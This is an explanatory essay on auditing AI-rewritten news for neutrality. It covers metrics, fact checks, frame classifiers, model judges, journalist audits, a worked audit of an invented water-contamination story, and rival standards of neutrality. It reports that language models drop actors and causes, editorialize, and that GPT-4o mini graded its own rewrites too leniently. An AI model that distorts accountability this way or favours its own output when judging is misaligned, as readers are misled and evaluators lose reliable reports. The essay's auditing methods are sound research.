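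The simplest version of cosine similarity compares word counts. The headline "Driver killed cyclist" shares two words with "Cyclist killed", which gives a score of 2 / (√3 × √2), or 0.82. It also shares two words with "Motorist killed cyclist", but that headline is longer, so the score is 2 / (√3 × √3), or 0.67. The headline that drops the driver therefore scores closer to the original than the one that only replaces "driver" with a synonym.

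Newer systems use a language model to produce the numbers, which are called embeddings. Embeddings reflect word order and place synonyms close together, so they would handle "motorist" better. Kuo and colleagues used them to compare the biased crime paragraphs with GPT-4o mini's rewrites, and the table shows these scores beside people's similarity ratings.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Human rating (−2 to 2) |
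|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.871 | 0.629 |
| Middle | 0.837 | 0.712 |
| Strong | 0.797 | 0.643 |

Cosine similarity fell as the prompts gave the model more freedom. The human ratings showed no such decline and ranked the prompts in a different order, but the ratings were so close that the order may be due to chance.

Even a perfectly measured cosine score would not distinguish good edits from bad ones. Changing "thugs" to "men" lowers it, and so does changing "anti-Muslim slurs" to "offensive remarks". A low score is a good reason for an editor to look at a paragraph, but paragraphs with high scores may also need checking, because removing one actor from a long paragraph may hardly change the score.

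### Claim-by-claim fact checking

A fact check splits the rewrite into separate claims and compares each with the original. This works well for catching invented facts, such as the second murder that GPT-3 added to a report of a femicide.

Park and colleagues fact-checked stories that their models had written in the voices of assigned narrators. Of 1,445 stories about crimes, attacks, disasters and similar events, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the source article. In 34.0 percent of these, at least one of two model judges flagged an accountability distortion, such as a missing actor. The published figures imply a rate of about 37 percent for all the stories about such events, so stories that passed the fact check were only slightly less likely to be flagged.

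The 34 percent figure is probably too high, since it includes every story that either judge flagged. Both judges detected a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories, or about 5 percent. By this stricter standard, the rate for all the stories was about 7 percent. The true number of distortions is uncertain, but by either standard the fact check was a weak filter.

The reason is that removing an actor or a causal link leaves no false sentence to find. A partial remedy is to run the check in both directions and compute two scores:

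- *support* = the share of claims in the rewrite that the original backs up
- *coverage* = the share of claims in the original that survive in the rewrite

The story about the housing agency makes four main claims: 40 families lost their homes on Monday, the agency evicted them, it had lost their payment records, and this loss led to the evictions. If a model shortens the story to "Forty families lost their homes on Monday", support is 100 percent but coverage is 25 percent.

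Coverage works only if someone lists the links between events as claims of their own, and it takes no account of order.

### Counting grammatical forms

Counting passives is easy, but a low count doesn't prove that the text still names the actors. Park and colleagues found that passives with no actor made up 11.6 percent of the verbs in the original articles, 9.6 percent in the summaries and only 5.9 percent in the narrated stories, even though the stories had lost far more actors than the summaries.

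A rise in the count is more informative. If a model turns "officers shot a man" into "a man was shot", the program will correctly count one more passive without an actor, because the rewrite has removed the officers.

Simple totals can also hide replaced details. The summaries and the stories contained specific time expressions at nearly the same rate, 0.92 and 0.94 per hundred words. But the summaries kept 51 percent of the time expressions in the articles, while the stories kept only 22 percent and added new ones. Part of this difference is probably an artifact, because the prompt required every story to open with a year and month in figures and the program matched exact strings. A reformatted date could therefore count as one expression lost and another invented.

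The stories mentioned places less often than the summaries did and kept fewer of the places named in the articles (32 percent, compared with 56 percent). A useful count therefore has to track particular items from one version to the next, not just add them up.

### Frame classifiers

A frame classifier is a program that learns from hand-labeled examples to recognize frames. In *Finding frames with BERT*, Jumle, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) trained one to give each paragraph one of six labels: human interest, conflict, morality, economics, attribution of responsibility, or no frame. The first five are "generic" frames, which can appear in stories on any subject.

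To compare two versions of an article, an auditor can run the classifier on every paragraph and compare the shares. Suppose that three of the five paragraphs in the original bakery story get the label "human interest", one "conflict" and one "no frame". In the rewrite, the classifier labels one paragraph "human interest", one "responsibility" and three "no frame". Half the sum of the differences measures the change:

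*½ × (|0.6 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0| + |0 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.6|) = 0.6*

Sixty percent of the story changed labels, mostly from human interest to no frame. An editor could then check what happened to the family in the rewrite.

Jumle and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.92 for their classifier. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. But in a further test the classifier identified none of the 14 paragraphs with a morality frame, because it was trained on so few examples. This is a serious gap for checking neutral rewriting, which often consists of removing moral judgments.

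The training material was also narrow: 372 web pages that Google and Bing returned for searches about two Swiss votes on pensions. Most of the pages were probably machine-translated, and a single research assistant labeled them all. A classifier trained on this material may work less well on other topics, such as American crime.

The largest problem is that generic frames are too broad. The label "attribution of responsibility" applies to any paragraph that suggests a person or group is responsible for a problem. A story that blames the housing agency for 40 evictions would get the same label as one that blames the tenants. A rewrite that swapped the culprit would therefore score zero for change of frame, even though this is among the worst things a rewrite can do. Jumle and colleagues recommend their method as a starting point for closer reading by people, and it is useful in the same way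 here.

### Extracting who did what, and who blames whom

A more precise method records which words a text attaches to each actor. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (Ali and Hassan, 2023) applies this method to 100 reports on the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, from CNN, The New York Times, Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. A program first identifies which words refer to the same person, so that "he" and "the suspect" both count as the gunman. It then uses each sentence's grammar to extract linked pairs of words, such as "teenage" with "gunman" or "shooter" with "kills".

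In the eviction story, this method would show that "agency" is the subject of "evicted" in the original and that "evicted" has no actor in the rewrite. A count of passives doesn't show which act lost its actor. The method would also detect a switch from "the man assaulted her" to "the conversation escalated", because the man would no longer be the subject of a violent verb.

The pairs still need interpretation. Ali and Hassan concluded that the two right-leaning outlets portrayed the gunman as younger because they described him as "teenage" and "young", which the left-leaning outlets did not. But the left-leaning outlets called him "18-year-old" 26 times, compared with 10 times in the right-leaning ones, and that also tells readers how young he was. Ali and Hassan had a program sort the pairs into frames, but the groups were not coherent, so they sorted them by hand.

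Ali and Hassan acknowledge that the method misses metaphor and placement. Its first step can also erase evidence, because replacing "gunman" with the man's name removes a loaded word before anyone has counted it. The rewrite being audited may have made the same change, so the auditor should keep the original wording alongside the name.

An auditor needs a separate list for accusations. Liang, Nicol and Zhang (2019), in *Who Blames Whom in a Crisis?*, trained a program to find "blame ties" in 998 newspaper articles about the financial crisis that began in 2007. A blame tie has a source, a target and a stated reason. When an economist argues that the Federal Reserve's low interest rates inflated the housing bubble, the tie runs from the economist to the Federal Reserve. The auditor could list the ties in both versions of an article and see which ones the rewrite removed or reversed.

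Their best program reached an F1 score of 0.70, while trained people averaged 0.94. Comparing two texts is more error-prone than analyzing one, because the program can miss a tie in either text. If it finds 70 percent of the ties in each version and its misses are independent, it will find an unchanged tie in both versions only 49 percent of the time. In another 42 percent of cases, it will find the tie in only one version and report a change that never happened. In practice, the two versions share most of their wording, so the program will often miss the same tie twice and give fewer false alarms. Current language models would probably do better than this 2019 program.

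Liang and colleagues also tested a design that learns who usually blames whom, for example that Democrats tend to blame Wall Street. This can help interpret an ambiguous sentence, but it is a bad feature in an auditing tool. If a rewrite deletes a Democrat's criticism of a bank, the program might still report the criticism because it fits the learned pattern. Another of their designs hides the names and relies only on the surrounding words, which would be safer.

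### Model judges

An evaluator can also give a language model both versions and ask it direct questions, such as whether any facts are missing. This method is inexpensive and flexible, and many studies in this field rely on it. Its value depends on how well the model's judgments match those of careful people.

Raw agreement exaggerates the match. Suppose a model and an editor each give a passing grade to 90 percent of rewrites, but choose them at random. They will both pass 81 percent and both fail 1 percent, so they will agree 82 percent of the time without any shared judgment. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

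*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. In the example both are 0.82, so kappa is 0. If the two agreed on 91 percent of rewrites, kappa would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Baris Schlicht and colleagues had Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 grade rewrites that news editors had graded on bias, facts, meaning, grammar and style. Kappa, which measured agreement with the editors, ranged from −0.05 to 0.20 across the 15 combinations of model and criterion. It was between −0.01 and 0.03 for whether the rewrites preserved the facts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both had a kappa of exactly 0 on grammar, which is the result when a judge gives every text the same grade.

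Those judges are old and were told not to explain their decisions. GPT-4o mini, which Kuo and colleagues used later, matched human judgments well on the original crime stories but was too lenient with its own rewrites. A judge that works on ordinary news may fail on rewrites, especially its own, so developers need to test it on both.

Park and colleagues let no model judge its own text and required the judges to quote the passages behind each finding, so an editor can check a result in seconds. The judges still disagreed on 65.9 percent of the accountability judgments that involved the perpetrator, compared with 2.7 percent of the others. The method probably explains part of this difference. A judge recorded whom a distortion concerned only after detecting one, so the many easy cases in which both judges found nothing fall into the second group.

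Three of the researchers then labeled 50 of the disputed cases without seeing the judges' verdicts or each other's. In 32 of these cases, the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred, and the researchers were unanimous on 13. In the other 18, the judges had disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change, and the researchers were unanimous on only 2. One researcher considered 15 of the 18 changes justified, while another considered only 2 justified. A version of kappa for three or more raters was 0.38 for the first group and −0.07 for the second.

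These were the hardest cases in the collection, so the low figures don't mean that people usually disagree this much. A neutral rewrite also has no narrator whose viewpoint might excuse a change. But an editor checking one must still decide whether a change is justified, for instance by the evidence or the need to save space. There is no reason to expect that decision to be easier for a model than for a person.

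Park and colleagues published each judge's verdicts separately instead of averaging them. A newsroom could do something similar by using two judge models from different companies and sending an editor every rewrite on which their verdicts differ. This would still miss errors that neither model detects.

### Audits by journalists

The largest human audits of AI and news have tested assistants that answer questions, not tools that rewrite articles. The BBC ran the first in December 2024, and Elliott (2025) described it in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. According to Owen (2025), BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers for accuracy, impartiality and how they represented the BBC's work.

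For the larger BBC-EBU study, the broadcasters put the same 30 core questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. In all, 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The BBC and the EBU gave them written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues.

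Among answers that used the broadcasters' own content, 11 percent of Gemini's had significant editorialization, compared with 7 percent of Perplexity's, 4 percent of ChatGPT's and 3 percent of Copilot's. An audit that looked only for added opinions would have ranked Copilot best, even though it had by far the most trouble with context, with significant problems in 23 percent of its answers. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest.

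The journalists also caught problems that a simple check of numbers would miss. ChatGPT made a common pattern look rare by writing that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analyzed in 2024, or about 11 percent. The figures 25 and 219 both appear in the source, but the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 percent.

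Project teams at each broadcaster checked that the evidence supported each significant issue. The report describes no equally thorough search for issues the journalists had missed, so the published rates may be somewhat low. But the broadcasters were judging how AI companies treated their own work, and they have an interest in showing that it needs protection.

The share of the BBC's answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between its two rounds, which suggests improvement. Some of the drop may be due to easier questions, because the organizers had to choose them further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories. The EBU (2025) planned to continue the research, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks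 that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed a lot since then, so those rates are out of date, but the pattern of failures may have lasted longer. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment.

To audit rewrites in the same way, journalists would need to compare the original with the rewrite and grade what the model removed as well as what it added. A sample of a few hundred articles would be enough to estimate how often a tool makes mistakes, but not to catch every bad rewrite before publication.

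### A worked audit

The following article is invented, as are all the numbers in this example.

> Mayor Dana Cole, a Democrat, gutted Eastfield's water inspections last year. The cuts left a broken pump undetected, and dirty water from it made 300 people ill in May, a state investigation found. Cole had ignored two warnings from the city's chief engineer, according to emails that the investigators released. Cole says the cuts saved $2 million. Residents sued the city in June.

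A model asked for a neutral version returns this:

> Three hundred people in Eastfield fell ill in May after a water pump broke. Under Mayor Dana Cole, a Democrat, the city had reduced water inspections the year before, which saved $2 million. Its chief engineer had warned twice, according to emails that state investigators released. Residents sued in June.

Neither version contains a passive verb, and a fact check of the rewrite would find at most one fault, the missing source for the $2 million. The auditor therefore starts by listing what the original contains and checking whether each item is still in the rewrite.

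| Item | In the original | In the rewrite | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Cole cut inspections; Cole ignored warnings; the engineer gave warnings; residents sued | The city cut inspections; the engineer gave warnings; residents sued | 2 of 4 |
| Causes | The cuts left the pump undetected; dirty water made people ill; the cuts saved money | The cuts saved money | 1 of 3 |
| Sourcing phrases | "a state investigation found"; "according to emails"; "Cole says" | "according to emails" | 1 of 3 |
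| Leading fact | Cole cut inspections | 300 people fell ill | 0 of 1 |

The details reveal more than the totals. The rewrite keeps only the cause that Cole offers as a defense, and states it as fact. It omits both of the mayor's own acts.

Some entries are debatable, so two people should make the lists separately and compare them before calculating the scores. For example, if "under Mayor Dana Cole" counts as keeping the mayor as the actor, the first score rises to 3 of 4.

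Next, the auditor compares the losses with the evidence. The state investigation traced the illness to the cuts, so "after a water pump broke" understates an established finding. "The city" is misleading if the investigators' report also shows that Cole ordered the cuts alone, but fair if the council voted for them. The new opening is a matter of judgment, since many editors would lead with 300 sick people. Changing "gutted" to "reduced" is reasonable because the article doesn't mention how deep the cuts were.

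To test for a political lean, the auditor changes "a Democrat" to "a Republican", leaves everything else alone and runs the same prompt again. One rewrite of each version proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose the auditor collects 20 of each, and Cole remains the person who cut inspections in 6 of the Democratic versions and 15 of the Republican ones. The difference between the two rates, 0.30 and 0.75, is 0.45, and its standard error is

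*√(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.14*

A gap of more than three standard errors is unlikely to be chance, so the model's rewrites of this article protect the Democrat more. The auditor would then repeat the test on many other articles, since the result might depend on something specific to water inspections. Using a fictional mayor like Cole helps because the model might recognize a real mayor's name and detect that the party was wrong. If Cole remained the actor in 6 of 20 rewrites for each party, the tool would be even-handed but would still usually hide who made the cuts.

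Finally, 200 people each read one version, chosen at random, and answer the same questions. They should be real people, since simulated readers overstated the effects of rewording in the headline experiments.

| Question | Answer counted | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters most here? | The inspection cuts | 70% | 25% |
| Who cut the inspections? | Cole | 92% | 55% |
| Why did people fall ill? | The cuts let a fault go unnoticed | 85% | 40% |
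| How sure is it that the cuts led to the illness? | Sure or very sure | 80% | 35% |
| How responsible is Cole? | Average from 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

With 100 readers per version, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be chance, and all of these gaps are much larger. The auditor can also use the readers' answers to see which losses matter. If nearly everyone who read the rewrite had still named Cole, the auditor could worry less about the phrase "the city".

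A third group could read the original with only "gutted" changed to "cut". If they answer the questions as the first group did, and find the article as fair as readers of the full rewrite do, then changing that one word was enough. In that case, the other changes removed the mayor and the cause without making the story seem fairer.

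## Whose standard of neutrality applies

An audit of the Eastfield story can show that a rewrite dropped the mayor and two of the three causes, but it can't settle whether the story should open with the mayor's cuts or with 300 sick people. With a rewriting tool, whoever writes the prompt usually makes that decision. Kuo and colleagues, for instance, treated racist quotations as bias in two of their three prompts, though many reporters would treat them as news. A prompt writer can take a standard from journalists, Wikipedia, audiences, victims' advocates, governments or AI companies, and the choice affects what readers learn.

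### Journalists

Many journalists see objectivity as a way of working. In *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue that reporters can't be free of bias but their methods can be objective. A reporter who sympathizes with a strike can still ask the employer for a response, check the wage figures and tell readers where each claim came from. Others can verify those steps, whatever they think of the reporter.

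The BBC's standard is "due impartiality", which its editorial guidelines define as impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject and to what the audience is likely to expect. An election report has to treat the main parties fairly, but a report on vaccines doesn't have to give equal time to the claim that they contain microchips. This avoids false balance, though an editor still has to judge how much attention each view deserves.

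News agencies make some of these judgments in advance. The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, advises reporters to avoid the vague term "officer-involved" and not to write "murdered" until a court has convicted someone. A model can follow such rules without doing any reporting.

In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman took a more critical view of these habits, arguing that they protect newspaper reporters from libel suits and angry bosses. Reporters present conflicting claims, add supporting facts, put contentious words in quotation marks and begin with the most important information. Tuchman compared these routines to the garlic a peasant might wear to ward off evil spirits. A reporter who quotes a senator's accusation and a rival's denial is safe from criticism, even if an hour spent checking the records would have shown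 who was right.

A routine that protects reporters can also serve readers. But Tuchman's criticism applies more strongly to a language model, which can produce the signs of careful reporting without doing any. For example, o3-mini wrote "viewed as permitting discrimination" without interviewing anyone.

### Wikipedia

Ashkinaze and colleagues summarize Wikipedia's neutrality policy in five rules. Editors should not state opinions as facts, seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. They should prefer nonjudgmental language and indicate how prominent each opposing view is, which Wikipedia measures by coverage in reliable sources. The rule against stating facts as opinions would forbid adding "tenants say" to the eviction story after the audit had confirmed what happened.

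The rule about prominence helps writers decide what to emphasize, which evidence about the event can't fully settle. If nine of ten reliable accounts of the Eastfield illness concentrate on the inspection cuts, an article should too, whatever its author thinks of the mayor.

Giving views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources requires editors to agree first on which sources are reliable. A view can also be prominent because those sources all made the same mistake. This problem is worst in breaking news. On the day of a police shooting, most outlets may have only the police statement, so an article that follows this standard will mostly repeat the police account.

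Wikipedia becomes neutral in large part because its editors keep arguing over the wording and can correct earlier edits. According to research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, the entry on "clean coal technology" contained 39 distinct facts, which editors rewrote in 142 different ways over three years. By another estimate, about 40 percent of edits to the site go to coordination, such as reaching consensus. A tool that rewrites an article in two seconds can apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but it can't reproduce this process.

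### Audiences

A publisher might instead call a text neutral if people on both sides accept it. This standard has democratic appeal, and people in a dispute often notice loaded words that outsiders miss. The reframed MSNBC headlines came close to meeting it, since both conservatives and liberals trusted them more than the originals.

It is difficult to choose a standard of neutrality because opposed partisans tend to see the same coverage as biased against their own side, which is called the hostile media effect. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same television news segments about a 1982 massacre in Beirut, in which a Lebanese militia allied with Israel killed civilians in two refugee camps. Much of the coverage concerned Israel's responsibility. Sixty-eight of the students were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and the rest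 had neutral or mixed views.

Pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students watched the same news segments. The pro-Arab students recalled 42 percent of the references to Israel as favorable and 26 percent as unfavorable, while the pro-Israeli students recalled 16 percent as favorable and 57 percent as unfavorable. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. The partisans who knew most about the conflict saw the most bias, so ignorance doesn't explain the disagreement.

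The outlet's reach also matters. Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave partisans a text about genetically modified food. Those who thought it came from a newspaper found it hostile, but the effect disappeared among those who thought it was a student's essay. Rewriting an article can't remove suspicion that comes from where it is published.

A tool that kept editing until nobody complained might never finish, or might stop only when the text had little content left. Partisans can also be too easily satisfied. People with extreme views on abortion sometimes rate a slanted article as fair when the slant hurts the other side.

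Audiences can still provide useful evidence if researchers ask what readers concluded as well as whether the text seemed fair. Since the Stanford students disagreed even about how many favorable references they had heard, researchers should compare people with similar politics who read different versions. If Republicans are randomly assigned to read either the original or the rewrite, a difference between the two groups' answers comes from the rewrite.

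### Advocates for victims

Groups that represent victims often want reporters to be more direct about who did the harm. *Dignity for Dead Women*, the British feminist organization Level Up's 2018 guidelines on reporting domestic violence deaths, tells reporters to place responsibility solely on the killer and to avoid speculating about "reasons" or "triggers". Under this standard, "Man murders wife" is better than "Woman dies after row". The work by Minnema and colleagues on femicide headlines has a similar aim.

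These groups have seen which phrases lead readers to blame the dead, and a newsroom may lack that knowledge. But "solely on the killer" can only be applied once someone has established who the killer is. Before a conviction, a model that applied the rule mechanically could call a suspect a murderer.

Advocates also disagree about whether news reports should name the perpetrator. No Notoriety, a campaign by the parents of a man killed in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, wants the media to limit use of mass killers' names because some killers want fame. This is compatible with calls for "naming the perpetrator" if that means mentioning that a person did it. For example, "A gunman killed 12 people" mentions the killer without making him famous.

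In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to write such a standard together. They ran workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news about gender-related violence, at first in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A phrase can mean different things in different countries, so to label consistently, the group had to limit how much context it considered and work toward what Gao and colleagues call "tactical consensus". A developer who downloaded the finished labels would not see the disagreements behind them. The group did not settle whether AI should have any role in this kind of reporting.

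### Governments

The United States government has had an official definition of neutrality for AI since July 2025, when President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget office's memo on carrying out the order, sets out its two principles:

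- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Much of this is sensible. Under the truth-seeking principle, how much doubt a model expresses should depend on the evidence, so the principle doesn't support adding "allegedly" to everything. The memo also lets agencies request a vendor's instructions to the model and the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired political prompts.

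The weak point is the word "ideological". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's example of a dogma, "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Vought's memo drops those three words when it restates the principle. They matter because a definition of neutrality whose only example comes from one political camp would fail the kind of paired test that the memo recommends.

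The rules were still in force in late 2026. Agencies had until March 11 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In October guidance, the Pentagon told military buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has partly retreated from the "unbiased AI principles" in its draft contract clause. Large technology companies had objected to the principles, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The version that became mandatory on October 19 drops most mentions of the phrase, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected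 that the term could mean "very different things to different people", Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

None of this binds a newsroom, but a company that adjusts a model to win federal contracts may sell the same model to publishers, who would then get the government's idea of neutrality without choosing it.

### AI companies

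AI developers have built tests that score political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative and from calm to heated. A grader model checks responses for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides to check whether a model helps equally with both.

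These tests are public and repeatable, unlike most newsrooms' claims to be fair. But each company chose its own definition of neutrality and used its own model as a grader. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 95 percent for even-handedness. Phan and colleagues later tested whether newer models from both companies used equal rhetoric about paired subjects, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored below 40 percent.

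The results are compatible, because a model can help both sides equally and still describe one more harshly. But they show how much a score depends on the definition of neutrality used. The score may also depend on the model version. In the same test, Grok 4.3 scored 25 percent, while the earlier Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47 percent.

The companies designed their tests for answers to users, so some of the faults the tests cover hardly apply to rewriting. For example, a rewritten article will rarely present an opinion as the model's own. One-sided coverage is more relevant, but a model that answers questions about policing fairly may still omit the officer when rewriting a crime story.

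### One sentence under six standards

Suppose a local website publishes this invented sentence: "A police officer murdered an unarmed 17-year-old in his own driveway on Friday." Nobody disputes that Officer Mark Dunn shot and killed Eli Ward. Police say Ward had a gun, his family says he was holding a phone, and prosecutors haven't decided whether to bring charges. The table shows a plausible rewrite under each standard.

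| Standard | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| News agency | A police officer shot and killed a 17-year-old in his driveway on Friday. Police say he had a gun. His family says it was a phone. |
| Wikipedia, while most coverage relies on police | A police officer shot and killed Eli Ward, 17, on Friday. According to police, Ward had a gun. |
| Acceptable to both sides | A 17-year-old died on Friday in a shooting involving police. |
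| Victims' advocates | Officer Mark Dunn shot and killed Eli Ward, 17, in his own driveway on Friday. |
| US government | A police officer shot and killed a 17-year-old on Friday. It is not yet clear whether he was armed. |
| AI companies | Any wording that the model would also use if Ward had shot Dunn |

All the rewrites drop "murdered", since no court has found that the killing was murder. They also no longer state "unarmed" as fact. A model could safely make both edits without deciding whose standard to follow.

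Every version includes the officer's role except the one designed to satisfy both sides. In the experiment by Moreno-Medina and colleagues, "died in an officer-involved shooting" made readers less likely to hold the officer responsible, so the wording that sounds least partisan also favors the police most. The AI companies' kind of test would catch this, because if Ward had shot Dunn, no newspaper would write that an officer had died in "a shooting involving a teenager".

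The hardest difference to resolve concerns the gun. The Wikipedia version reports only the police claim, and the advocates' version leaves out the dispute, so readers of the two would probably reach opposite conclusions about whether Ward was a threat. The news agency's version includes both claims, while the government version includes neither and states the uncertainty directly. Calling either of these biased would be a stretch, but only the agency's version identifies who is making each claim.

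### "Super intelligence"

A government can try to settle wording itself, as Trump did on September 29, 2026, when he ordered executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in applicable settings, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

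In the meantime, the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, this definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. A program that forecasts bus ridership therefore counts as super intelligence.

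Trump defends his new name for AI as more accurate. On November 28, he criticized the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence" and announced that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" he wrote in another post, according to Mollman in *Fox News' Brit Hume Rebukes Trump Over Demand to Rename AI*. Bream kept using "AI" in the next day's broadcast. Brit Hume, the channel's chief political analyst, replied that Trump and everyone else could call it what they liked.

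The accuracy argument has some force for the most capable systems, but the order also applies the name to the bus forecast. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Someone who reads that a city has bought "a super intelligence system" for its buses could reasonably believe it bought something far more powerful. "Artificial" means only that people built the system.

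The new term has opponents on both the left and the right. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and many of the critics Mollman quotes are conservatives. The radio host Erick Erickson called the new term "Latinx for Republicans", after a gender-neutral word for Latinos. Federal agencies mix the two terms. The State Department's web page about Pax Silica, a project to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

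A rewriting tool that always preferred official terms would change "AI" to the administration's term, "super intelligence", and one that followed common usage would do the reverse. Attributing the term works better than either rule. Harper's article about the Pentagon quotes a memo that says "DoW" and explains that this stands for the Department of War, the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. Elsewhere it uses "Pentagon". A news story could likewise say "AI, which the administration calls 'super intelligence'", and leave quotations unchanged.

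A federal press office has been told which term to use and can instruct its tool to use it. The 2025 order allows judgments that the user asks for. But a developer that built the new term into a model for every customer could violate the order's ban on hidden partisan judgments.

### Whether any wording is neutral

So much disagreement can suggest that neutrality doesn't exist. No story can include everything, and evidence can establish whether a claim is true but not how much it matters. Writers also have to put the facts they choose in some order. Phan and colleagues compare "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" with a version that reverses the two halves. The facts are the same, but each version emphasizes whichever half comes last. Splitting the sentence in two doesn't help, because one half still has to come first. On this view, a tool that promises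 neutral news is hiding somebody's choices about what to include and how to order it.

The argument is right about selection and order, but it doesn't follow that every wording is equally slanted. Every map leaves things out, yet a map with the river on the wrong side of town is worse than one without the footpaths. A similar comparison is possible for news. Let *a(W, q)* be the share of readers of wording *W* whose answer to question *q* fits the evidence. Wording *W* is fairer than wording *V* if

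*a(W, q) ≥ a(V, q)* for every question *q*, and *a(W, q) > a(V, q)* for at least one.

The questions here are ones evidence can answer, such as who acted, why, and how sure anyone is. "A police officer shot and killed a 17-year-old" is probably fairer than "A 17-year-old died in a shooting involving police", because more readers will know who killed him, and their answers to the other questions should be no less accurate.

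Many pairs of wordings can't be ranked this way. If one version makes the cause clearer and another makes the uncertainty clearer, neither is fairer by this definition. The same is true of the two sentences about the speech, if readers learn the same facts from both. In these cases a model has no good reason to replace the reporter's version with its own.

Someone still has to choose the questions and decide what counts as evidence. A list that never mentioned race, for example, would make it easy to remove the motive from a story about a hate crime. But people can read the list, object to it and add questions, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a model.

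### Remedies

If no standard satisfies everyone, a publisher can at least show which one it used by publishing the prompt, which takes little effort. X published the instructions Grok used to explain posts, and this allowed Tsirtsis and colleagues to trace most of a political lean in the explanations to a single line of the instructions.

But a model may not follow the standard its developer publishes. Ashkinaze and colleagues had three models from 2024 or earlier decide whether Wikipedia edits were biased. Half of the edits were biased and half had already been corrected. The models were right 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving them the full text of Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 percent of the edits biased. The models also flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called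 Barack Obama a hypocrite, although the sentence clearly attributed the insult to the advertisement. Newer models may do better, but a newsroom would have to test that.

Marking each edit is much more informative than a general notice because it tells readers what the model did in that article. At the end of Mollman's article, for example, Newsweek discloses that reporters and editors used an AI assistant called Martyn "to produce this story", which could mean anything from checking commas to writing the first draft.

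Even when edits are marked, readers may be unable to verify them without the sources. The crowdworkers who preferred GPT-4's Wikipedia rewrites to the human editors' versions saw the changes marked in both, but had no sources to check them against.

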